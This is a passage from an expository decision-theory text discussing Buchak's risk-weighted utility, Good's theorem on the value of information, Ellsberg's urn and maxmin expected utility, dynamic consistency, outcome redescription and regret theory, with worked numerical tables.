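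Game theorists call such a result sub-optimal, but the standard view is that it need not involve irrationality, because each player did the best she could given what the other would do. The minority who disagree usually think that the players can agree on a joint plan and each do her part, which is resolute choice for a group. Buchak applies the same alternatives to a single agent. If the agent's time-slices ought to cooperate, a rational agent will be resolute and collect the bonus. If they have no such duty, the loss is unfortunate, but the agent has violated no norm.

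The comparison has a weakness, however. Players who reach a bad result usually want different things, as the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma do. Buchak's two players want the same money, have the same utilities and the same r, and differ only in what they know. Two expected utility maximisers with shared utilities and the same initial beliefs would never conflict in this way. The uninformed one would gladly leave the choice to the informed one. A critic can therefore blame the conflict on the scoring rule rather than on the division of the agent into time-slices.

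This moves the charge of irrationality from the agent's actions to the preferences that make precautions necessary. According to Briggs, choosing a dominated strategy is irrational because it is worse by the agent's own standards and defeats the aim of choosing the act with the best consequences. Buchak accepts this about choices but denies that it extends to preferences. The agent in the example prefers L1 with the bonus to L1 without it, so it does not prefer the dominated strategy. It would choose that strategy only if it had to treat its later choice as fixed.

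Buchak admits that her theory cannot be combined with both sophisticated choice and the claim that norms of rationality apply to an agent over time. She adds that resolute choice may be the better option if the moments of one life have a unity that separate people lack. The defence of paying the fee therefore requires the view that each choice should be judged separately, and that an agent can predictably lose money over time without being irrational at any point.

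### Can the agent simplify its decisions?

Briggs's second criticism is about convenience. Most real decisions involve too many possibilities to consider one by one, so people group them. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. Not buying has a utility of 0, and buying has the following utilities.

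| | Topping with additive | Topping without additive | No topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

An expected utility maximiser can work out the average utility of a cursed yoghurt and of an uncursed one, then combine the two averages, weighting each by its probability. Briggs objects that Buchak's agents can't do this, because the value they give to one part of a gamble depends on the other parts.

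Buchak replies that they can do it for some groupings. Suppose the six cases are equally likely and r(p) = p². From worst to best, their weights are 11/36, 9/36, 7/36, 5/36, 3/36 and 1/36. The cursed cases contribute −32.4 to the score and the uncursed ones 3.5, so the agent does not buy. Making the uncursed cases better or worse would not change the −32.4, provided that the chance of a curse stayed the same and every uncursed case remained better than every cursed one.

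Grouping by topping doesn't work. The four cases with a topping contribute −18.9, but they would contribute −16.1 if a cursed yoghurt without a topping were worth −55 instead of −45, even though they themselves would be unchanged. The agent can consider a group separately only if no case outside it ranks between its best and worst cases. Buchak calls such groups contiguous. She suggests that the restriction may be a virtue, because a sensible buyer thinks about the curse before the topping.

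But a group that is contiguous for one option may not be for another. Tickets 1 to 11, for example, are not contiguous in L2, because they include the best and worst results and the other 89 tickets rank in between. An agent comparing many options may therefore find no grouping that suits them all, which makes the theory harder to use, though Briggs's point does not require the agent to be irrational.

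### Good's theorem

An expected utility maximiser would never turn down Briggs's bonus. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before making a decision never lowers such an agent's expected utility. He wanted to explain why an agent should collect new evidence instead of acting on what it already knows. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

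The proof is short. Suppose the information will be exactly one of E₁, …, Eₘ, and write EU(a | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act a given Eₖ. If the agent chooses a now, its expected utility is

p(E₁)EU(a | E₁) + … + p(Eₘ)EU(a | Eₘ).

If it waits, it can choose the best act for each result, so its expected utility is

p(E₁) max EU(· | E₁) + … + p(Eₘ) max EU(· | Eₘ),

where each maximum is taken over the available acts. Every term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first, whatever a is, so waiting is at least as good. It is strictly better if some result that could occur would make another act better than the one the agent would choose now.

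The theorem assumes that the agent conditionalises (its new probabilities are its old ones given what it has learned) and then maximises expected utility. The information must also be free in a broad sense, so that learning it does not itself change the outcomes. Learning how a detective novel ends, for example, may make the novel less enjoyable. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the proof's hidden presuppositions.

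The proof doesn't work for the example agent because the agent's score for an act isn't a sum with a separate term for each result. This does not make the agent averse to all information. The table shows how the agent and an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would score the choice between L1 and L2 after different kinds of news.

| What the agent will learn before choosing | Example agent | Expected utility maximiser |
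|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.09 |
| Whether the ticket is one of 1 to 11 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Whether ticket 1 has won | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Exactly which ticket has won | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The example agent would pay to learn whether ticket 1 has won before it chooses. It could then choose L1 if ticket 1 has won and L2 if it hasn't, which gives it a 10% chance of $5M and otherwise $1M. This is better than L1. The agent avoids only news that would lead it to take G when G might still pay nothing.

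Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. Information misleads an agent in the instrumental sense when it gives the agent good reason to do something that turns out worse than what it would otherwise have done. Learning that the winning ticket is one of 1 to 11 misleads the example agent if ticket 1 has won and helps it if one of tickets 2 to 11 has. The agent is ten times as likely to benefit as to lose, but the loss matters more to it.

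### Refusing information in general

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence, not just those Buchak's rule allows, leads an agent to refuse free information in some situation. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. It has to choose between these two gambles, and someone offers to toss the coin first and tell it the result. If it accepts and learns that it will not get C, it will choose A. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing the gamble with A, so the agent prefers to stay ignorant and choose the gamble with B. The same argument works for any other probability.

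Together with Good's theorem, this means that an agent that satisfies the other axioms never refuses free information if and only if it satisfies independence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, point out that people who make the Allais choices always want to refuse free information in one of the two Allais problems. Those who prefer G to $1M don't want to know whether the ticket is numbered 1 to 11 when choosing between L1 and L2, and those who prefer $1M to G don't want to know this when choosing between L3 and L4.

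One objection Wakker considers is that receiving information may affect the agent in other ways, for instance by frightening it or making it responsible for what it knows. He replies that a model should include such effects explicitly and that his argument assumes there are none. Another objection is that information may be attractive only because it leaves fewer cases to think about, so Wakker also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes analysing its decision.

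The third objection is that the argument tacitly assumes dynamic consistency, which would make it nearly circular. Wakker answers that the agent only has to foresee that it will choose A, and need not approve of this in advance. This is correct, but he does assume that the agent will choose between A and B as if C had never been possible. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a resolute agent therefore has no reason to refuse the information. It can always listen and then do what it would have done anyway, so information adds new plans without removing any old ones. Machina's agent, which still takes into account the 89% chance that did not come up, can also listen and keep its $1M.

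Wakker concedes that his argument may look circular for another reason. Whenever someone refuses information, a defender of independence can say that the information was not really free. He therefore suggests that we might read his paper less as a proof that independence is rational than as a proposal about how decision theorists should set up their models. His argument still clarifies the choice for anyone who violates the axiom. They must either let past risks or plans affect their later choices, or accept that they will sometimes want to know less about a decision that matters to them, even though they expect to respond rationally to what they learn.

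### Is it at least an epistemic fault?

An agent has an instrumental reason to look at evidence if doing so will help it get what it wants. It has an epistemic reason if looking will make its beliefs more accurate, whether or not it ever acts on them. Buchak's 2010 paper distinguishes the two. Defenders of risk aversion could use this distinction to compromise, saying that refusing free evidence is sometimes the best way to pursue one's aims but always an epistemic failing.

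Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails. They judge an agent's decision to look at information by how accurate it can expect its beliefs to be afterwards, and they apply r to this expectation. Their reason is that r describes how an agent pursues its goals, not what the goals are, so it should still apply when the goal is accuracy.

Campbell-Moore and Salow also need a measure of accuracy, and they require one on which an agent considers its own degree of belief better than any other. The usual measure is minus the square of the gap between the agent's degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. This measure doesn't meet the requirement when r(p) = p². Suppose an agent with that r believes to degree 0.65 that it will rain. Its own belief has a risk-weighted score of −0.296, while a belief of 0.5 would score −0.25 whatever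 the weather, so the agent would want to change its mind without any new evidence. For r(p) = p², one measure that meets the requirement divides the usual score by the degree of belief or by 1 minus it, whichever is larger.

Suppose the agent can look at a barometer, which is equally likely to read low or high. A low reading would raise the agent's belief in rain from 0.65 to 0.7, and a high one would lower it to 0.6. The numbers are from Campbell-Moore and Salow, and the weather setting is added here.

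| Reading and weather | Probability | Accuracy if the agent looks | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, no rain | 0.15 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| High, no rain | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| High, rain | 0.30 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Low, rain | 0.35 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Risk-weighted score | | −0.470 | −0.455 |

The agent does better by not looking. The barometer misleads the agent in the first and third cases and helps in the other two, but the first case is the worst, and r gives it extra weight. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that similar examples exist for every smooth r that gives each probability strictly between 0 and 1 less than its full weight, whichever suitable measure of accuracy the agent uses. These examples typically involve evidence that would change the agent's belief only a little.

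Their conclusion depends partly on the standard we choose. If an agent may evaluate its inquiries by any rationally permissible attitude to risk, and neutrality is one of these, looking at free evidence is always permitted, though not always required. A more basic worry is that their measure of accuracy depends on r. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit a referee with observing that this undercuts one attraction of Buchak's theory, which was meant to keep an agent's attitude to risk separate from what it values.

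Going back to the usual measure alone doesn't help, because the agent still gives looking a lower score than not looking (−0.303 against −0.296). Looking scores higher only if we also drop r and take a plain average, which gives −0.225 against −0.2275. So a defender of the compromise could say that r governs the pursuit of money and other personal aims but not the pursuit of truth. This would preserve the idea that evidence is always worth having, but the defender would have to explain why an agent may be cautious about its wealth and not about its beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether we should reject this kind of risk aversion or accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically rational.

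Resoluteness also helps less here than it did with the lotteries. The agent could resolve to keep its belief at 0.65 whatever the barometer reads, and looking would then score exactly as well as not looking. But if it ignored a reading that it considered relevant, it would be believing against its evidence, whereas an agent that keeps $1M because it planned to makes no comparable error.

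## Does the case change when probabilities are unknown?

The example agent knows the probability of every result and departs from expected utility theory only in how it weighs those probabilities. In most real decisions nobody knows the probabilities. Savage's theory covers these cases by deriving an agent's own probabilities from its preferences. It relies on the sure-thing principle, which has the same role as independence in the theory for lotteries. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate this principle because people avoid bets whose chances they don't know. Economists call such unknown chances ambiguity.

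Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can choose between bets on its colour.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, one third in the first pair and two thirds in the second. But a yellow ball pays the same on both bets within each pair, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. No utility function can explain the choices. The only results are $100 and nothing, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers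 red to black must think a red ball more likely than a black one, and one who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow must think the opposite.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that produces these preferences. The agent has a set of probability functions instead of one, calculates each bet's expected utility under every function in the set, and chooses the bet whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

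For the urn, every probability function in the set assigns red a probability of one third. The probability of black ranges from 0 to two thirds, and yellow gets the rest. If the agent values every dollar equally, it scores a bet on red at $33.3 and a bet on black at $0, because there may be no black balls. It scores a bet on red or yellow at $33.3, because there may be no yellow balls, and a bet on black or yellow at $66.7, because those colours together always make up sixty balls.

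When the agent knows the probabilities, its set of probability distributions has one member and the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Allais's prizes, it would choose L2 and L4. It violates the axioms only when it lacks information, so its defenders don't have to justify the Allais choices.

A coin toss shows how the agent violates the independence axiom. The agent prefers red to black. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it gets its chosen bet or a bet on yellow. If it chose black, its chance of winning is half the chance of black plus half the chance of yellow, which is one third whatever the urn contains, so the combination scores $33.3. If it chose red, its chance of winning may be as low as one sixth, so the combination scores $16.7. The agent therefore prefers the combination with black.

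The agent also prefers a coin toss between the bets on black and yellow to either bet alone, since each alone scores 0. The mother who tosses a coin for her children has a similar preference, but for a different reason. The agent prefers the toss because an urn that is bad for one bet is good for the other, which gives it some protection. Samuelson's argument about exclusive branches is a difficulty here, since after the toss the agent holds only one of the bets and has lost that protection.

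Bleichrodt and colleagues built their experiment around this kind of protection. They used 200 numbered cards. The 100 odd cards and the 100 even cards each included 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in the same unknown proportion. Participants picked one colour for odd cards and one for even cards, and won €10 if the drawn card matched. Someone who bet on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones had a 33.5% chance of winning whatever the proportion, slightly more than the 33% chance of a bet on red. Participants then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even, which removed the protection, and chose again.

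Of the 157 participants, 42% were neutral about ambiguity, and about two thirds of these satisfied both dynamic consistency and separability. About a third of all participants disliked ambiguity. In this group, violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of separability. The experimenters saw each person's second choice for only one kind of card, so they had to assume the person would have chosen similarly for the other.

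### Planning black and choosing red

Ellsberg's urn produces a similar reversal without a coin. Suppose a yellow ball will pay $100 whatever the agent does, and the agent must also choose between betting on red and betting on black. It plans to bet on black, because black or yellow scores $66.7 and red or yellow only $33.3.

Someone then looks at the ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow. The natural way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to each member. If the urn contains n black balls, the chance that the ball is red is now 30/(30 + n), which is one third if n is 60 and 1 if n is 0. The chance that it is black ranges from 0 to two thirds. Red therefore scores $33.3 and black $0, so the agent bets on red. The news has made the agent's position less certain in one way, because it held a bet with a known chance of two thirds and would now hold one with an unknown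 chance.

An agent that foresees this will pay any fee below $33.3 to fix its bet on black in advance, much as the example agent pays to keep its $1M. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives such an agent a safe alternative. In the urn case, before the news, it can settle for $50 if the ball is red or black and $100 if it is yellow, which scores $50. The plan to bet on black would score more, but the agent knows it would switch to red, so it takes the safe alternative. If yellow paid nothing, the safe alternative would score only $16.7, and the agent would decline it and bet on red, as planned.

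### Are these choices absurd?

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as a rational response to ambiguity must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as aversion to information or sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs.

The urn can illustrate both. An agent that judges each choice by what lies ahead would give up as much as $33.3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow before it bets, because the news would lead it to choose red. The example agent avoids news about tickets 1 to 11 for the same reason. Alternatively, the agent can listen and still bet on black. But if yellow had paid nothing, it would now bet on red with the same evidence and the same prizes ahead, so its bet depends on $100 that it can no longer win.

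Siniscalchi offers an answer to the charge about information. He accepts that agents who violate the sure-thing principle will normally be dynamically inconsistent, and he wants to define exactly what sensible planning means for them. He takes his account from Strotz, whose "consistent planner" chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. Such a planner has to predict her own choices correctly, but nobody can observe those predictions directly. Economists usually deal with this by treating her plan as the solution to a game between her several selves. Siniscalchi objects that this gives up the usual idea that the individual is the one who acts, and does not explain what it means for a single person to plan consistently.

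He therefore starts from the agent's present preferences over whole decision trees. In the urn, when yellow pays $100, the agent prefers a tree that offers only a bet on black to one that offers a bet on either colour. It is indifferent between the tree that offers both colours and one that offers only red. These two preferences show that it expects to choose red and would rather not have that option. A single agent holds both at the same time, and an observer could discover them by offering it a choice of trees.

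On this account, an agent that refuses information may be limiting its future options rather than avoiding knowledge. If its bet on black were already fixed, it would not mind hearing whether the ball was yellow. This makes the refusal intelligible without the division into time-slices that Buchak used to defend the sophisticated agent. It does not answer the complaint that a better-informed agent with more options should not expect to do worse. Siniscalchi shows that such an agent can rank decision trees in an orderly way, but under that ranking, removing an option the agent could decline is still worth $33.3 to it.

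### Sets that prevent the reversal

Another answer is to restrict the sets of probabilities an agent may have. Epstein and Schneider (2003) take dynamic consistency as the main axiom in *Recursive multiple-priors* and show that it leads to sets with a special shape, which they call rectangular, and to updating each probability in the set by Bayes' rule.

A set of probabilities is rectangular for news about yellow if it pairs each of its probabilities that the ball is yellow with each of its probabilities of red given that the ball isn't yellow. The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular, because the number of yellow balls fixes the number of black ones. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red given that the ball isn't yellow is one third, and if there are sixty, it is 1.

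We can make the set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, so that any probability of yellow from 0 to two thirds can be paired with any probability of red given not-yellow from one third to 1.

| Bet | Score with Ellsberg's set | Score with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.3 | $11.1 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| Black or yellow | $66.7 | $0 |

The agent now prefers to bet on red or yellow from the start, so it no longer changes its mind when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. But the new set of probabilities for red includes 1/9 and 1, even though the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The agent therefore gives a bet on black or yellow no value, although 60 of the balls would win.

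Shrinking the set does not help either. If every member gives red a probability of one third, the chance of not-yellow multiplied by the chance of red given not-yellow must always equal one third. Because any value of the first can be combined with any value of the second, this holds only if each has a single value. The set then has one member, so the agent maximises expected utility. Hill (2020) notes in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that no rectangular set of this kind can produce Ellsberg's preferences.

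The restriction is therefore hard to defend as a general rule about rational belief. Epstein and Schneider claim only that dynamic consistency is intuitive in a wide range of situations, and Hill quotes them as admitting that ambiguity may make it "problematic" in some settings. The difficulty also extends beyond the maxmin rule, which uses only the worst of the possible probabilities. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found a similar condition for a rule that averages over them, with a penalty for ambiguity.

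### Updating with the plan in mind

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep Ellsberg's preferences and change how the agent updates. They compare two versions of the choice, one in which the third colour pays nothing and one in which it pays the prize. Their agent carries out its plan in both, so how it updates its set of priors must depend on the plan as well as on what it learns.

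One update would work for the urn. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it discards every probability function on which there are fewer than 20 black balls, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. The chance of black now ranges from 0.4 to two thirds, so black scores $40. The chance of red ranges from one third to 0.6, so red still scores $33.3. The agent bets on black, as planned. If yellow had paid nothing, the plan would have been to bet on red, and the agent could have kept all its probability functions.

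Like Machina's agent, this one gives up separability to keep its plans. But what the other tickets would have paid affects only how Machina's agent compares prospects, not its probabilities. If the set describes the new agent's beliefs, then its beliefs about the number of black balls depend on the prize for yellow, which is no evidence about the urn. One can avoid this objection by treating the set as a summary of the agent's preferences that mixes belief with caution, though economists disagree about how far the two can be separated in these models. But a set read this way only records the agent's choices, so it gives the agent no independent reason for them.

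### What does the agent expect to learn?

Hill argues that the reversal rests on a mistake about what dynamic consistency requires. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences between plans agree with the preferences it expects to have in the situations it is planning for. Theorists usually assume that these situations are the ones in their own decision tree. Hill thinks the relevant tree is the one the agent has in mind, which he calls its subjective tree.

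His example is an investor in a company testing a drug. She knows the drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but not how the remaining probability divides between good and bad results. Regular, good and bad results correspond to red, black and yellow. The standard argument assumes she expects to learn only whether the result is bad. But she might think the company could publish full results, report only whether they are good, or stay silent until she has to invest.

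Suppose the agent with the urn thinks it may be told whether the ball is yellow, or may be told nothing. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will prefer red, and if it learns nothing, it will still prefer black or yellow. No preference in advance could agree with both. Hill's version of dynamic consistency therefore requires agreement only when one bet is at least as good as another in every situation the agent expects, and better in some. That bet must then also be better in advance.

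Hill gives numbers for such a case. The agent has a two-thirds chance of hearing nothing and a chance between 1/12 and 1/6 of hearing that the ball is yellow. Otherwise, the agent hears that it isn't yellow. The table applies his numbers to bets of $100.

| Bet | Told yellow | Told not yellow | Told nothing | In advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $0 | $33.3 | $33.3 | $27.8 |
| Black | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
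| Red or yellow | $100 | $33.3 | $33.3 | $38.9 |
| Black or yellow | $100 | $0 | $66.7 | $52.8 |

The agent has Ellsberg's preferences in advance and satisfies Hill's principle, although it updates without considering what yellow would have paid. However, its advance probabilities for red range from about 0.28 to 0.47, even though it knows that one ball in three is red. Hill shows that other preferences can satisfy his principle, so this may be a defect of the example and not of the argument.

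A critic can tell the agent that it will learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill replies that if the agent believes this and is dynamically consistent, its set of probabilities must be rectangular, and it will not have Ellsberg's preferences. A dynamically consistent agent that does have those preferences must be thinking of a different decision tree. An economist who finds that an agent's set is not rectangular should therefore check her model of the agent's problem before calling the agent inconsistent.

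This is good advice for modellers but a less convincing defence of the agent. Someone can fully understand what they are about to be told and still prefer black or yellow, because they know that sixty balls win. By Hill's own principle, this person is inconsistent. To become consistent, they would have to change their probabilities for the colour of a ball because someone has promised to report on it.

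Hill accepts this consequence in his analysis of free information. He argues that choosing to receive information changes what an agent expects to believe later, and that a consistent agent may have to adjust its present beliefs to match. The standard argument that such agents avoid information leaves out this adjustment, because it uses the beliefs the agent has if it refuses the information to evaluate both options. Hill compares this to ignoring how insurance can affect the chance of damage. But insurance can do so by making owners less careful with their property, whereas asking about the ball's colour doesn't affect what colour it is.

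He also proves that an agent satisfying his principle turns down information only if accepting it would mean losing other information it expected to get. Suppose the agent expects to learn whether the ball is red, and is offered the chance to learn whether it is yellow. With Hill's numbers, it accepts if it would still learn about red. It may refuse if learning about yellow would replace learning about red. When the choice is between betting on red and betting on black, Hill's numbers give a score of $33.3 for betting at once and $13.3 for waiting to learn about yellow. Yet a bet on red wins with thirty of the ninety balls either way. The score falls because, after accepting, the agent thinks the chance of red could be as low as 2/15. Losing information may be a good reason to refuse an offer, but it is hard to see why it should make the agent doubt how many red balls there are.

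### Ignorance compared with caution

For choices made at a single time, not knowing the probabilities seems to justify violating independence better than a taste for security does. An agent that assigns black a probability of exactly one third goes beyond its evidence, since nothing it knows favours thirty black balls over ten or fifty. Ellsberg's choices also lose no expected utility on that estimate, because it makes red and black equally good bets. The example agent, by contrast, gives up 0.09 in expected utility when it chooses L1 over L2, even though it knows the probabilities.

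But ignorance supports only the set of probabilities. An agent could admit that it has no precise probability for black, bet as if it were one third, and satisfy the sure-thing principle. To get Ellsberg's preferences, we have to add that the agent should be cautious about what it doesn't know, and that attitude needs a defence just as r does. The maxmin rule is an extreme form of caution. If the set allows for an urn without black balls, the agent prefers a certain dollar to a bet on black and doesn't care whether the bet pays $100 or $1,000. This conflicts with Buchak's requirement that any possible improvement count for something. A narrower set avoids the problem. If the agent is sure that there are at least ten black balls, it values the $100 bet at about $11 and the $1,000 bet at about $111.

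The two kinds of agent face much the same difficulty when they make choices in sequence. Siniscalchi works through an Allais problem for a rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities, as the example agent does, and this agent too takes a safe option because it foresees a later choice that it would rather avoid. Hill's point about subjective trees also applies to the example agent. If the agent might hear nothing before choosing between L1 and L2, it will prefer L1 when it hears nothing and L2 when it hears that one of tickets 1 to 11 has won, so Hill's principle allows it to prefer L1 in advance. Neither kind of agent can use this defence against a money pump, because an agent in a money pump by definition knows the whole problem beforehand.

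Not knowing the probabilities does have one advantage when choices are made over time. Sarin and Wakker's theorem allows a rank-dependent agent that also ranks whole plans by its rule to depart from expected utility in only one stage. But they also showed that a maxmin agent with a rectangular set of probabilities is dynamically consistent, and such an agent can be cautious at every stage. The agent must know in advance which questions will be answered before it chooses, and its evidence must be compatible with a rectangular set. An investor who knows nothing about a drug could have such a set without contradicting anything she knows, but Ellsberg's agent cannot, because it knows how many of the balls are red.

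## Does describing outcomes more finely restore the axiom?

The arguments about the Allais choices have so far counted $0 as the same outcome whichever lottery it came from. A defender of expected utility can question this, because someone who chooses L2 and gets nothing has given up a certain million, while someone who chooses L4 and gets nothing has only missed an unlikely win. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues that this difference is why the 1% chance of nothing in L2 matters so much, and treats it as a reason to drop the axiom. It can also be a reason to keep the axiom. If the two results are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and someone who chooses L1 and L4 may be maximising expected utility.

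In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine this strategy as a defence against several counterexamples, including Allais's and Ellsberg's. We can work out what the strategy requires in Allais's case.

### How bad must the disappointment be?

The agent can keep utilities of 0 for $0, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M, but assign −d to getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million.

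| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | −d | 2 | 1 | 1.09 − 0.01d |
| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| L4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

An expected utility maximiser chooses L4 over L3 whatever d is, and chooses L1 over L2 if d exceeds 9. So the disappointment must be more than nine times as bad as the ordinary difference between having $1M and nothing. With d at 9, someone who had just won nothing in L2 would value a pill that removed the disappointment as highly as a 90% chance of getting the million after all.

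The value of d can be smaller if $5M is only slightly better than $1M. If the utility of $5M is 1.2, any d above 1 is enough. The redescription is therefore believable for someone who places little value on further millions, but much less so for someone who considers $5M twice as good as $1M and still chooses L1.

The mother who tosses a coin for her treat considers it equally good for Rosa or Tom to get it, so any extra utility for getting it after a fair toss, however small, makes the toss better than an outright gift. She also no longer prefers a coin toss to both of its results, because "Rosa gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Rosa simply gets the treat". Once Rosa has won, the mother has no reason to toss again, because giving Rosa the treat already counts as giving it to her after a fair toss. The mother can therefore keep to the result while considering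 only what can still happen.

### When every choice satisfies the axiom

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, the axiom no longer rules anything out. Suppose every result of L1 counts as a different outcome from every result of L2. We can then give all of L1's results a utility of 1 and all of L2's a utility of 0, and the agent maximises expected utility by choosing L1. If it chooses L2, we swap the numbers. We can do the same for someone who throws away a free lottery ticket. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes this objection about requirements of rationality in general, since any series of choices would satisfy them under a sufficiently fine description.

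Buchak adds that without restrictions on how outcomes are described, we also cannot tell what the agent believes. If all of an option's results have the same utility, its expected utility is the same whatever their probabilities, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities. In her book she presented this as half of a dilemma. Descriptions fine enough to fit every preference leave too much undetermined, but restricting them enough to avoid this means they cannot fit the preferences of agents who follow her rule.

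In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In one of his examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and the preferences are no longer circular.

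*Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. It treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. In the trip example, the person may rationally care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that Rome was or wasn't on offer. The outcomes are therefore described only as "at home and a coward" and "at home and not a coward".

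Gustafsson considers whether his rule leads to contradictions. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but able to tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference between one lump and two, and between two and three, then one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, yet one and three are different. He answers that the person can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart indirectly, because the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup and the two-lump cup does not.

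### Do these rules settle anything?

To apply either rule to Allais's lotteries, we have to ask whether it is rational to prefer the $0 in L4 to the $0 in L2. It is if the $0 in L2 comes with a painful feeling, because it is rational to want to avoid pain even if the feeling is itself unreasonable. Someone with an irrational fear of spiders, for example, has a good reason to avoid them. We can likewise treat the mother's outcomes as different if fairness to her children is a sensible thing to care about, which few people would deny.

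The example agent, with r(p) = p², has no such feelings. Its $0 in L2 differs from its $0 in L4 only in what else might have happened. Whether a rational agent may care about that difference is close to what the two sides already disagree about, so neither rule is a neutral test here. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats all the $0 results in Allais's table as one outcome when it concludes that the choices violate independence. By its own principle, treating them as one outcome is correct only if rationality requires indifference between them.

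Someone can accept that rationality requires indifference between the more finely described outcomes and still defend the Allais choices by appeal to Buchak's weighting of a gamble's worst result. The outcomes then count as the same, so the choices violate the axiom, and we still have to decide whether violating it is irrational. Rules for when outcomes count as the same can settle that question only for people who already think that the shape of a gamble matters only through its effect on outcomes.

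### Regret and disappointment

In 1982 the economist David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, turned regret into a formal theory. An agent feels regret if the option it rejected would have paid more, and rejoices if it would have paid less. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a formula of Bell's in which the agent gets x, would have got y from the other option, and has a utility of

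x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)), with λ above 0.

If x is greater than y, the agent gains at most one unit from rejoicing. If x is smaller, regret grows at an increasing rate as the gap widens.

Koch and colleagues apply this to Kahneman and Tversky's version of the common-ratio effect. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If separate draws settle the two lotteries, an agent with this utility function makes both choices whenever λ is at least 0.003.

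This is less impressive as a psychological explanation once the numbers are worked out. When λ is 0.003, getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $3,000 hurts as much as losing about $8,100, and missing $4,000 hurts as much as losing about $163,000. In the second choice, the agent rejects the $3,000 lottery almost entirely because choosing it would bring a 15% chance of the larger regret. A λ of about 0.0023 would also work, but missing $4,000 would still hurt as much as losing more than $10,000.

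The assumption of separate draws matters too. In the version with 100 tickets, one draw settles both lotteries. If ticket 1 is drawn, someone who chose L2 gets nothing when L1 would have paid $1M, and someone who chose L4 gets nothing when L3 would have paid $1M. If this regret lowers utility by d, L2 scores 1.09 − 0.01d against 1 for L1, while L4 scores 0.20 − 0.01d against 0.11 for L3. Both preferences switch when d passes 9, so the agent chooses either L1 and L3 or L2 and L4. Adding regret about missing $5M on tickets 2 to 11 makes no difference, because it too is the same in both pairs. Regret about what the other lottery would have paid therefore can't explain the Allais choices when the tickets are shared, and the loss of utility has to come from having given up a guarantee.

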